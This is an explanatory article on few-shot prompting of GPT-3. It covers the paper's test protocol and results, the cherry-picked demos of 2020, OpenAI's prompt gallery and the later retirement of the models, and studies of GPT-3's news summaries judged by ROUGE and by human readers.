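# Few-shot prompting of GPT-3: the tasks it was shown to do and what they say about general capability

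## What few-shot prompting is and how GPT-3 was tested with it

Few-shot prompting is a way to get a language model to do a task by including a few worked examples in its input. The method became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a model that could answer trivia questions, translate, correct grammar and do short sums without being trained specifically for those tasks. OpenAI later sold access to the model, and the company and its users published long lists of things it could do. People have disagreed ever since about how much such lists reveal about general ability.

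### Language models and prompts

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the opening "The capital of Germany is". Given those words, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a good model puts most of it on "Berlin". To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

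p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that models do not learn while in use. Their weights stay fixed after training, but the text they are given, called the prompt, can still guide what they produce. The prompt has to fit in the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words at roughly 0.7 words per token, and it had to hold the examples, question and answer. Some current models can take in a million tokens.

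GPT-3, as OpenAI first described it, was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next token. Most modern models go through two more phases of training after that, according to *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). An instruction-tuned model is one whose further training taught it to follow instructions. A base model, by contrast, continues the text it is given, and may not continue it as the user intended. For example, the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), reports that when the researchers gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a proposed news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies and follow-up tweets. They solved the problem by putting three earlier news articles in the prompt.

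### Zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

In 2020 the usual way to make a language model good at a task was fine-tuning, in which researchers changed the model's weights by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Fine-tuning gave strong scores, but it required a new dataset for every task, and a model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

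Brown and colleagues compared three alternatives, all of which leave the weights alone:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt holds an instruction in ordinary language and no worked examples.
- **One-shot:** the prompt holds one worked example, normally along with an instruction.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt holds several worked examples, as many as the window allows, with or without an instruction.

An in-prompt example is a worked input and output of this kind. The prompt below follows the paper's format for correcting grammar. The first two pairs are invented, and the last input is one the researchers gave GPT-3 after their own examples.

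```
Poor English input: She have two brother.
Good English output: She has two brothers.
Poor English input: He did not went home yesterday.
Good English output: He did not go home yesterday.
Poor English input: Janet broke Bill on the finger.
Good English output:
```

The prompt contains no explicit instruction to correct anything. The model computes a probability distribution for the token after the last colon, and the pattern above it makes the start of a corrected sentence likely. Software adds the chosen token and repeats the step until the sentence is complete. A base model left running would probably write another "Poor English input:" next, so the user has to stop it at the line break. GPT-3's continuation was "Janet broke Bill's finger." It also turned a clumsy sentence about Mary arranging for John to rent a house cheap in St. Louis into good English, but changed the meaning by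 dropping the word "cheap".

In-context learning means doing better at a task because of what the prompt contains, with the model's weights unchanged. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally. The context C consists of an optional instruction and k worked examples, x is the new input, and the prediction is the candidate answer y that the model scores highest given C and x. The survey also notes that in the rest of machine learning, "few-shot learning" usually means adjusting a model's parameters on a small number of examples, which in-context learning does not do. The word "learning" is debatable, since the examples might teach the model something or might only indicate which familiar task to perform.

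### Earlier attempts to state the task as text

Before GPT-3, researchers had already built single models that handled many tasks, with each task described in words. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, recast ten tasks as question answering. A translation item became a passage plus a question asking for its translation into German. They trained one network on all ten tasks jointly, using labelled data that included 87,599 reading-comprehension questions and 196,884 sentence pairs for translation. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, put a short prefix such as "translate English to German:" before each input and trained a model called T5 to produce the right output text. In both projects, the task description selected among tasks that the researchers had trained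 the model to do.

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, did not use that training. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that a general system should estimate the probability of an output given both the input and the task, p(output | input, task), and that the task can be part of the text. Web pages already contain many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, so a model that predicts web text well enough should learn some of them. They trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of web text and then tried it on standard tests. For translation, they filled the prompt with pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", and for factual questions they included sample questions with answers.

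By the later definitions that is few-shot prompting, although Radford and colleagues called it zero-shot because it involved no further training. This change of meaning matters when comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3 scores. GPT-2's results were weak. Its English-to-French translation was slightly worse than replacing words one by one using an automatically built dictionary, and it correctly answered 4.1% of the items in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

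### The test protocol

GPT-3 has largely the same design as GPT-2 but is much bigger, with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. All eight also had the same 2,048-token context window, so comparing them shows the effect of size when little else changes.

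The researchers ran the models on a large set of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with scoring rules. For every test item, they drew K examples at random from the task's own training set, separated them with line breaks, added the test item without its answer and let the model continue the text. K was typically between 10 and 100, because that is how many examples fit in the context window; for the factual question sets it was 64. More examples usually helped, but not always. Where a task had a separate development set (labelled items kept aside for tuning), the researchers tried several values of K on it and used the best one on the test set. A few-shot score therefore drew on more labelled data than the prompt contained, though still on much less than fine-tuning uses.

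Multiple-choice items did not require the model to write anything. The researchers computed how probable the model found each option as a continuation and took the highest. Since a long option multiplies more probabilities together and so comes out lower, they generally compared likelihood per token. On three benchmarks they used a different correction:

P(option | question) ÷ P(option | "Answer:")

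Dividing in this way lowers the score of an option that would be a likely phrase after any question. Scoring by likelihood can only select one of the listed options, whereas a user who asks for a free-text answer may get something that isn't on the list.

For free-text answers, the software used beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial answers at each step. The scoring method was the standard one for each benchmark. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it equals a reference answer, F1 gives partial credit for shared words, and BLEU, the usual measure for translation, counts the short word sequences that the output shares with a human translation.

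The tasks fell into nine groups. One was close to plain prediction, such as completing a sentence or choosing the right ending for a story. Five others covered factual questions, translation, working out what a pronoun refers to, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The seventh was SuperGLUE, an established suite of language-understanding tests, and the eighth was about judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last group, which the researchers mostly devised themselves, included arithmetic, unscrambling words and using invented words.

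When a model is trained on a large part of the web, its training data may include test items or their answers, a problem called contamination. Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlaps before training, but a bug in the filter left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. So they flagged every test item that shared a run of words with the training text, typically 8 to 13 words long, and scored the model again on the rest. This flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed. They marked two results with an asterisk and left out several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data. The check suggests that contamination had little effect on most scores, but the unflagged items could be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation. The researchers raise this possibility and think it unlikely.

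### What the tests found

Across the 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, average zero-shot performance rose steadily with model size, and few-shot performance rose faster. Brown and colleagues took this to mean that larger models make better use of what is in the prompt, but they warned that the average is not a rigorous measure in itself.

Individual benchmarks vary a lot around that average. LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fits the claim well. Switching from zero-shot to few-shot prompts, with the examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, cut the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% and raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. On Natural Questions, few-shot prompting raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.64% to 1.72% and the largest model's from 14.6% to 29.9%. The large model's gain is far bigger in percentage points but smaller as a ratio (about two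 times against nearly three), so whether few-shot performance "rose faster" depends on which measure is used. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the benefit of examples shrank at the last step up in size, from almost 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model to 7 for the full GPT-3, because the full model's zero-shot score was already high.

GPT-3's accuracy on factual questions could also vary widely between the three settings. It took these tests closed-book, with no documents to consult. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of two fine-tuned systems: a version of T5 that also worked closed-book, and RAG, which could look up passages in a store of 21 million documents.

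| Benchmark | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Fine-tuned T5 | Fine-tuned RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 44.5 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both systems without fine-tuning. On the other two sets it trailed both, and it did badly without examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in those two sets, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of what GPT-3 had read. The answer keys give this some support. For a TriviaQA question about the painter Marcel Duchamp, the key accepts more than a dozen variants of the name, including his pseudonym R. Mutt. For a Natural Questions item about who played a television character, the target answer is an actress's full birth name, her dates and her stage name.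 A model given no examples is unlikely to guess that format. Part of the rise from 14.6% to 29.9% may therefore come from GPT-3 picking up how to phrase answers it already had stored, though the scores alone don't show how large a part.

The weights were identical in all three columns, so each figure describes a model together with a prompt. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, settings and tools under which a model shows what it can do, and it was part of working with these models from the start. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced GPT-2, attributed the model's results on such tasks to "prompting the trained model in the right way". It also said that a good sample took a few tries, and that even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. A benchmark score includes the bad samples, which someone who publishes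 a single impressive output can leave out.

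## The public lists of things GPT-3 could do

The press and most of the public learned about GPT-3 through demos rather than benchmark scores. A demo is a published example of a model doing a task, usually with one or a few chosen outputs. Within weeks of the model's release, people were compiling lists of demos, and OpenAI later built a similar gallery of ready-made prompts.

### The launch of the API

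On 11 June 2020, about two weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, OpenAI opened a private beta of its API, which let other people's software send text to a model and get the continuation back. In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) said that, unlike AI systems designed for a single use, the API had a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface that people could try on virtually any English-language task. Users could "program" it by few-shot prompting, giving it just a few examples of what they wanted. OpenAI added that success generally varies with the complexity of the task, but gave no success rate for any task.

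OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: selling access would help pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models, and it could cut off anyone who misused them. As a result, anyone could look at a demo, but only people OpenAI had admitted could check it. By September, tens of thousands had applied to an academic access programme that was starting with a very limited number of researchers.

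### The demos and lists of summer 2020

Some of the best-known demos showed GPT-3 writing code. Sharif Shameem, an early user, posted videos of it writing parts of web pages from plain descriptions, such as five buttons that each have a random colour and number. According to Gwern Branwen, a writer who published a long page of his own GPT-3 experiments, the code would often work or need only minor fixes. Other users posted examples of GPT-3 writing database queries and shell commands, retelling film plots in emoji and turning legal language into plain English. Dale (2021), in *GPT-3*, lists headlines about the model from eight outlets between June and August 2020 and judges that it got far more coverage than a technical advance in the field normally would. He also quotes a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "The GPT-3 hype is way too much".

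The people who compiled demo lists differed in how much they disclosed about where the outputs came from. On the code-sharing site GitHub, swyx (2020), in *gpt3-list*, sorted links under headings such as code, design, finance, music and therapy, and described them as things people claim GPT-3 can do, "unverified but links to sources". All fourteen links under the code heading lead to Twitter posts. Each entry is a link with at most a short label, so a reader can't tell how many tries an output took or whether someone edited it. One entry is for image completion, although GPT-3 takes in and returns only text. swyx did include a section of failures, and he quoted a developer's warning that a success rate of 30–40% means a failure rate of 60–70%. That developer had been generating joke tweets, and had found only 5–10% of GPT-2's usable.

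Kaj Sotala posted a collection of more than a dozen reports on an online forum. In one, GPT-3 recognised a case of asthma from a short description, and in another it nearly passed a telephone interview for a software job. Sotala warned that one item might be fake and mentioned light editing in a couple of others, but kept no general record of retries. Some retries were mentioned only in the comments. One reader posted a coherent conversation with the model about the future of AI. Asked by another reader how often they had pressed "undo", the poster said they had requested a new answer whenever the model's reply was evasive or nonsensical, sometimes several times for the same question.

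That conversation took place in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. Many people used it because they had no access to the API. It was a poor substitute because, according to Gwern, the game's makers had trained the model further on text adventures, it used only about the last 1,000 tokens of context, and the first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2. The philosopher Raphaël Millière also used AI Dungeon, to produce a widely shared piece in GPT-3's voice, and was unusually open about his method. Synced (2020), a technology news site, reported that he disclosed "cherry-picking at two levels": he had replaced some sentences with later tries, and he published only the two most interesting responses. Millière still thought the results remarkable, but he wrote that serious assessment would need the API, many trials per task and no cherry-picking.

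Gwern came closest to giving a success rate by reporting how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. With GPT-2, he read 50 to 100 poems for each one he selected. With GPT-3, he read about five, and perhaps as few as three. That figure excludes the failed prompts he tried before finding a good one. He also described using the API's "best of" setting, which generates several completions and returns only the most probable one according to the model, so some selection happens before a person reads anything.

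### What retries do to a demo

Suppose a prompt gives a good output with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one good output in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a prompt works with probability p = 0.1, and someone tries it n = 20 times and posts the best result. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the prompt instead worked nine times out of ten, the chance would be almost exactly 100%. A successful demo is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely with the good prompt as with the bad one, so a reader who sees one learns very little about which prompt produced it. If the person had promised to post the first output, whatever it was, a success would have been nine times as likely with the good prompt.

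A crowd produces the same effect without anyone retrying. If 10,000 people each try something once and the success rate is 1%, about 100 of them will succeed. If only those 100 post their results, readers see a hundred demos and no failures, and every poster can honestly say that it worked the first time. Trying was also cheap. Dale reports a leaked price plan with a free tier of 100,000 generated tokens, enough for 500 outputs of 200 tokens each.

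By Gwern's judgement, one in five of GPT-3's poems was good, compared with one in 50 to one in 100 of GPT-2's. At those rates, a 90% chance of getting at least one poem worth showing takes 11 tries with GPT-3 and 114 to 230 with GPT-2. GPT-3 was therefore at least ten times as likely to write a good poem, but a reader who saw one selected poem from each model, without these rates, might see no difference.

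Selecting parts of outputs can have an even larger effect than selecting whole outputs. In September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an essay under a headline that credited all of it to a robot. Dale points to a footnote in which the editors explained that GPT-3 had produced eight essays and that they had picked the best parts of each. If each sentence in a ten-sentence text has a 70% chance of being acceptable, all ten are acceptable only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A person who accepts or rejects whole texts would then need to generate about 35 of them on average, or 350 sentences, to get an acceptable one, while a person who regenerates single sentences would need only about 14 sentences. Real sentences depend on each other, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

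Shameem's demos still show that GPT-3 could produce code for a working web page from at least one prompt, since he could not have got one by picking from random strings. They don't show how often it could do so. How much that matters depends on whether the user can recognise a good output. A programmer can run the code and try again if it fails, but someone who asks a factual question usually can't check the output so easily because, as Dale points out, you can't tell a right answer from a wrong one unless you already know it.

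Many early products relied on users to select the output. Dale describes tools that expand notes into emails or write advertising copy, where the user can accept, reject or edit the result, and he thinks this is crucial to their success. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications by March of that year, with tens of thousands of developers and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. These figures are evidence that people found GPT-3 worth building on, but they don't measure how well it did any task. OpenAI described three products in detail but gave test results for only one, from the search firm Algolia, which reported precision of 91% or better in tests on 2.1 million news articles. For the other two, OpenAI gave a description and a quote from the chief executive.

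### OpenAI's gallery of 48 prompts

By then OpenAI also had a library of starter prompts for "dozens of use cases", which users could open in the Playground, its web page for trying out models. In January 2023 this gallery had 48 entries, each with a prompt, settings and one sample response. OpenAI gave every entry between one and four labels:

| OpenAI's label | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
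| Generation | 34 | recipe, advertisement, grammar correction |
| Transformation | 22 | film title to emoji, meeting notes to summary |
| Code | 12 | fixing a Python bug, finding a function's running time |
| Translation | 8 | JavaScript to Python, first person to third person |
| Conversation | 7 | sarcastic chatbot, text messages with a friend |
| Classification | 5 | sentiment of a tweet, keywords |
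| Answers | 4 | general questions, help with JavaScript |

The labels are applied loosely. The entry that turns English into French, Spanish and Japanese doesn't have the "Translation" label, while the one that writes very short horror stories does. The 48 entries also cover fewer than 48 different tasks, since two classify the sentiment of tweets, two explain code, two write database queries and two write calls to an API.

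Only four of the 48 prompts have several worked examples. The two question-answering entries have seven and eleven, the film-to-emoji entry has three, and the sarcastic chatbot has four earlier exchanges. In the prompt with eleven, five of the examples give a question mark as the answer to a question about a made-up name or word, to get the model to do the same when it can't answer. Another eight entries have one example. Four of those are tasks such as finding airport codes or inventing product names, and the other four are chatbots whose prompt includes a single earlier exchange.

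The remaining 36 entries, three-quarters of the gallery, have no worked example. Most give an instruction, such as to correct a sentence to standard English, but some don't. One of these is a passage about neutron stars followed by "Tl;dr", the internet abbreviation that introduces a short summary. Another is a line of web-page code that breaks off where the colour should be.

Earlier versions of the prompts probably had more examples. OpenAI noted that it had modified users' prompts for the analogy maker and the third-person converter so that they would need fewer examples, and by January 2023 neither had any. Other descriptions seem to date from older prompts. OpenAI described the classification entry as sorting items "via example", but its prompt only names three companies and asks for the category of the first. The spreadsheet entry's description mentions a long prompt, but the prompt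 is two lines.

The likely reason is that the models had changed. The sample requests with the prompts call text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model, and the notes on the bug-fixing entry refer to Codex, OpenAI's family of code models. Instruction tuning greatly improved responses to prompts of this kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of its outputs, and named the result InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. The gallery therefore shows what OpenAI's models of 2022 could do, mostly without examples, and is weak evidence about few-shot prompting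 of the original GPT-3.

The list is easier to check than a tweet, though, because OpenAI published the prompts and settings. One setting, the temperature, controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. In 25 of the 48 entries it is zero, so the software always picks the most likely token and retries give nearly the same output. For those entries, any selection of good results must have come from trying different wordings or inputs. The other 23 are mostly creative or conversational, and their outputs vary from run to run, so one sample response is weak evidence of how the software usually performs. OpenAI doesn't seem to have polished the samples much, since the French translation begins "Quels sont les chambres", with the wrong gender.

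### The gallery and recorded use

Ouyang and colleagues also had contractors sort tens of thousands of customer prompts into ten kinds of use, which allows a rough comparison with the gallery. In the table below, "new writing" covers the eleven gallery entries labeled only "Generation", plus the horror stories. The counts for questions, classification and code are based on OpenAI's labels, and those for summaries and extraction are based on the task in each prompt. An entry can count in more than one row.

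| Task | Gallery entries (of 48) | Share of recorded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| New writing and ideas | 12 (25%) | 45.6% generation, 11.2% brainstorming |
| Answering questions | 4 (8%) | 12.4% open, 2.6% about a given text |
| Summarising | 3 (6%) | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 5 (10%) | 3.5% |
| Extracting information | 4 (8%) | 1.9% |
| Code | 12 (25%) | no separate category |

The gallery has far less open-ended writing than recorded use does, and more classification and extraction. Some of this difference is expected, since a gallery is meant to show variety and doesn't need many prompts for the same task. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between their customers' prompts and public benchmarks, whose designers favour tasks that are easy to score automatically. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts. More than half of the requests had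 no answer key, so the researchers had to rely on human preferences.

However, the percentages cover only prompts that people typed into the Playground to try an early version of InstructGPT, and over 96% of the researchers' data was in English. Prompts written as instructions were uncommon among those sent to plain GPT-3, so the figures don't show how people used that model in 2020. The researchers also excluded all data from customers who ran the API in finished products, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. A company that sorts thousands of customer messages a day sends the same opening every time, so its requests would have shrunk to one or a few even if finished products had been included. The 3.5% for classification is therefore a share of the distinct prompts people tried by hand, and classification's share of the API's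 total work could have been much higher.

The gallery and the usage data aren't fully independent either. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated each kind of use with invented prompts based on real ones, and several are nearly identical to gallery entries, including the sarcastic chatbot and a customer who wants to cancel a subscription. Either users were starting from OpenAI's ready-made prompts, in which case the gallery partly shaped the usage data, or the researchers borrowed from the gallery.

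### The withdrawal of the original models

A published prompt can be used to check a demo only while the model is still available. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire its older models in six months. It also labelled its original interface, which returns a continuation of the user's text, as "legacy". By then, a newer interface designed for chat accounted for 97% of the API use of its GPT models.

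On 4 January 2024 OpenAI shut down the four base models in its API: ada, babbage, curie and davinci (the full GPT-3). OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the same shutdown date for text-davinci-003. For the Codex models it lists 23 March 2023, three days after OpenAI gave notice. A user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Old models are already gone :(, it said January 4th!* that they still needed GPT-3 to test documentation.

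Programs that asked for "davinci" did not necessarily stop working, because OpenAI had arranged for such requests to go automatically to a replacement, davinci-002, which is a different model. Anyone who reran a 2020 prompt under the old name after that date would have got an answer from davinci-002 rather than GPT-3. OpenAI has since shut down the replacement too. It set the shutdown for 28 September 2026, and in November it no longer listed davinci-002 among upcoming shutdowns.

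Rerunning a demo today therefore tests a different model. If the prompt works, it may still have failed in 2020, because newer models are better. If it fails, the original demo may still have been genuine, because prompts that suit one model don't always suit another. OpenAI notes that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown, so they might still be able to rerun a demo on the original. Everyone else has to rely on saved outputs and on tests that researchers ran while the models were available. For most entries on the 2020 lists, nobody recorded how many tries failed, and outsiders can no longer measure the failure rate.

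## Summarising text

Researchers carefully tested summarising while GPT-3 and its successors were still available, but only after the demos had spread. OpenAI's gallery had three summarising prompts. One put "Tl;dr" after a passage, another asked for a summary that a second-grader (aged seven or eight) could follow, and the third asked the model to turn rough meeting notes into prose.

### Prompts that look like ordinary text

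Andrew Mayne, a former magician, demonstrated GPT-3 to reporters, politicians and developers for OpenAI. In *GPT Demo Set List* he compares his routine to a set list of tricks and names the second-grader prompt as one of his favourites. The original version is a short story rather than a request. It begins "My second grader asked me what this passage means:", gives the passage, and ends "I rephrased it for him, in plain language a second grader can understand:". A base model would most likely continue this with a simple retelling of the passage. The gallery's later version, which Hyland Tech Outreach's *OpenAI* page reproduces, directly instructs the model to summarise the text for a second-grade student. This wording suits an instruction-tuned model.

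The "tl;dr" prompt is even shorter, and it works because of how people write online. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read". Readers first used it to complain about long posts, and writers then began adding it to their own posts, followed by a short summary. Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, collected 4 million pairs of text and summary from ten years of Reddit posts and comments. They checked 1,000 random pairs and found 95% correct. A quick search of two large collections of web pages found over 2 million more pages with the abbreviation. One of those collections, Common Crawl, supplied most of GPT-3's training text. To predict such pages well, a model has to give a high probability to a short summary after a long passage and "tl;dr", even with no worked example in the prompt.

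The gallery's description of the entry contained a broader claim, that the API "understands how to perform a number of tasks with no instructions". But "tl;dr" works as an instruction for anyone who has seen how people use it, or any model trained on text that uses it, even though no sentence in the prompt tells the model what to do.

"Tl;dr" is also a loose instruction. Völske and colleagues noticed that Reddit users write a TL;DR for purposes other than summary, such as asking a question or passing judgement. One post about packing coffee equipment for a trip ends with a TL;DR that asks which grinder to buy. About 970,000 of the 4 million TL;DRs shared a noun phrase with the text above them, a figure the researchers treat as a lower bound on the number of true summaries. A base model has learned from all of these, so it may well continue "tl;dr" with a question or a joke.

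### How ROUGE scores a summary

The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference summary and counts the words they share. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, is usually reported as an F1 score:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in summary + words in reference)

Suppose the reference is "The council voted on Monday to close the old bridge", and two systems produce these summaries:

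- **A:** "Councillors decided to shut the ageing bridge."
- **B:** "The council voted on Monday to keep the old bridge."

Summary A is right, but it shares only three words with the reference ("to", "the" and "bridge"), so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 3 ÷ (7 + 10) = 0.35. Summary B reports the opposite of what happened and scores 2 × 9 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.90. The other common versions of ROUGE also score B higher. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and A scores zero and B 0.78. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with gaps, and here it gives the same scores as ROUGE-1.

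In 2019, Radford and colleagues tested the "TL;DR:" prompt on GPT-2. They put it after news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and used ROUGE to score the first three sentences the model wrote. The average of the three ROUGE scores was 21.40 out of 100 and fell to 15.03 without the prompt, so the prompt did affect the output. However, three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.55. Copied sentences have an advantage on this dataset because the reference summaries reuse most of the article's wording. GPT-2's summaries also often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

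The GPT-3 paper has no summarisation benchmark. When people began showing off GPT-3's summaries in the summer of 2020, they had no published score for the task to compare them with.

In September 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues) gave evidence that ROUGE can be an unreliable measure of summary quality. The researchers trained smaller models of the GPT-3 type to summarise Reddit posts. Some models learned to imitate the posters' own TL;DRs, and others were trained further on people's choices between pairs of summaries. When both summaries in a pair came from the imitating models, the one that human labellers preferred also had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from the model trained on people's choices, which wrote better summaries, this fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

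### What readers preferred

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, ran what they call the first systematic study of prompted summarisation. They compared three systems:

- text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which got only the article and a request to summarise it in a given number of sentences
- BRIO, a model fine-tuned on news articles paired with summaries
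- T0, a model trained on many prompted tasks, including the standard summarisation datasets

The researchers took 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from spring 2022, too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. Three judges picked the best and worst summary of each article. The researchers deliberately gave the judges no definition of a good summary, and asked them to go by what they would want to see while browsing the web.

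By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best (or joint best) for 58% of the CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO and 8% for T0. For the BBC articles, the figures were 57% for GPT-3, 30% for T0 and 20% for BRIO. All three judges preferred GPT-3's summary for fewer than 30% of the articles, so tastes varied a lot. GPT-3's summaries were also longer, which may explain some of the preference. Its one-sentence BBC summaries averaged 28 words, against about 20 for the other systems. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference for their own best models fell by about five percentage points.

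ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. On 500 older CNN articles from the standard test set, GPT-3 scored 24.7 on ROUGE-L and BRIO scored 31.4. On the BBC test set, the scores were 20.6 and 41.0. Researchers had generally taken a gap of five points or more as a reliable sign that people would prefer the higher-scoring system. People had judged summaries of different articles, but Goyal and colleagues saw no drop in the quality of GPT-3's summaries on the older ones.

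The likely cause is that systems score higher on ROUGE when they imitate the style of the references. T0 beat GPT-3 on the three datasets that were part of T0's training and lost on a fourth that wasn't. Automatic checks that compare a summary with the article did no better. GPT-3 scored low on several of them for factual accuracy on most of the datasets, although the researchers rarely found an error when they read its summaries. Other researchers had built and tuned those checks on the output of fine-tuned models, which make different mistakes.

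So someone who had seen a few good GPT-3 summaries on Twitter would have predicted readers' opinions of them better than someone who trusted the standard score. But this study used an instruction-tuned model, whereas the 2020 demos came from a base model.

### Instruction tuning, examples and bad references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, tested both kinds. Crowd workers rated ten models' summaries of 100 articles from the CNN and *Daily Mail* dataset and 100 from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Three workers judged each summary as faithful to the article or not, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the results. The researchers inferred the size of the small instruction-tuned model from its name in OpenAI's API.

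| Model and prompt | CNN/Daily Mail: faithful | CNN/Daily Mail: coherence | XSum: faithful | XSum: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), no examples | 76% | 2.65 | 80% | 2.78 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 99% | 3.95 | 69% | 4.69 |
| Small instruction-tuned model (350 million), no examples | 88% | 4.02 | 81% | 3.90 |
| text-davinci-002, no examples | 99% | 4.15 | 97% | 4.41 |
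| text-davinci-002, five examples | 98% | 4.13 | 77% | 4.83 |
| The datasets' own reference summaries | 84% | 3.20 | 37% | 4.13 |

With no examples in the prompt, a small instruction-tuned model did better than a base model 500 times its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than size for zero-shot summarising. The base model often failed to follow the request or went off topic. After summarising an article about a luxury handbag, for example, it added a question like those on school worksheets, "What is the main idea of the article?"

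Five worked examples removed most of this gap on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. GPT-3 could therefore already write a decent summary, but the zero-shot prompt had not elicited one. Tests on newer models also suggest that good summaries don't always depend on instruction tuning. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 small models and found that most families did about equally well before and after instruction tuning. The versions without it often wrote summaries that were more consistent with the facts.

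On XSum, the same kind of few-shot prompt made the summaries more coherent but less faithful. Each XSum reference summary is the first sentence of a BBC article, removed from the text that the model has to summarise. If a name or number occurs only in that sentence, the reference contains a fact that the remaining text doesn't support. Crowd workers rated only 37% of these references as faithful. With five of them in the prompt, text-davinci-002's faithfulness rating dropped from 97% to 77%, which suggests that it imitated the references by adding unsupported details.

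Bad references also make ROUGE less reliable. Across the systems in the study, ROUGE-L on XSum had a slight negative correlation with faithfulness (−0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the references with summaries by freelance writers, the correlation became much more positive.

In one comparison, freelance writers were paid $4 an article for summaries of about 50 words. Judges saw these paired with summaries by text-davinci-002, without knowing which was which. They preferred the writers and the model about equally often, but agreed with each other hardly more than they would have by chance. The model copied stretches of about 12 words from the article, while the writers copied about two. Copying makes it easier to stay faithful, so the model's high faithfulness on short news articles may not carry over to tasks that need more rewording.

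### Fluent summaries and faithful ones

These studies measure several qualities of a summary that a reader of a demo can easily confuse. Fluency is how well the summary reads, coverage is how much of the important content it includes, and faithfulness is whether the source supports everything in it. A reader can judge only fluency from the summary alone. By 2023, fluency hardly distinguished one model from another, and Zhang and colleagues didn't rate it because nearly all the output was fluent.

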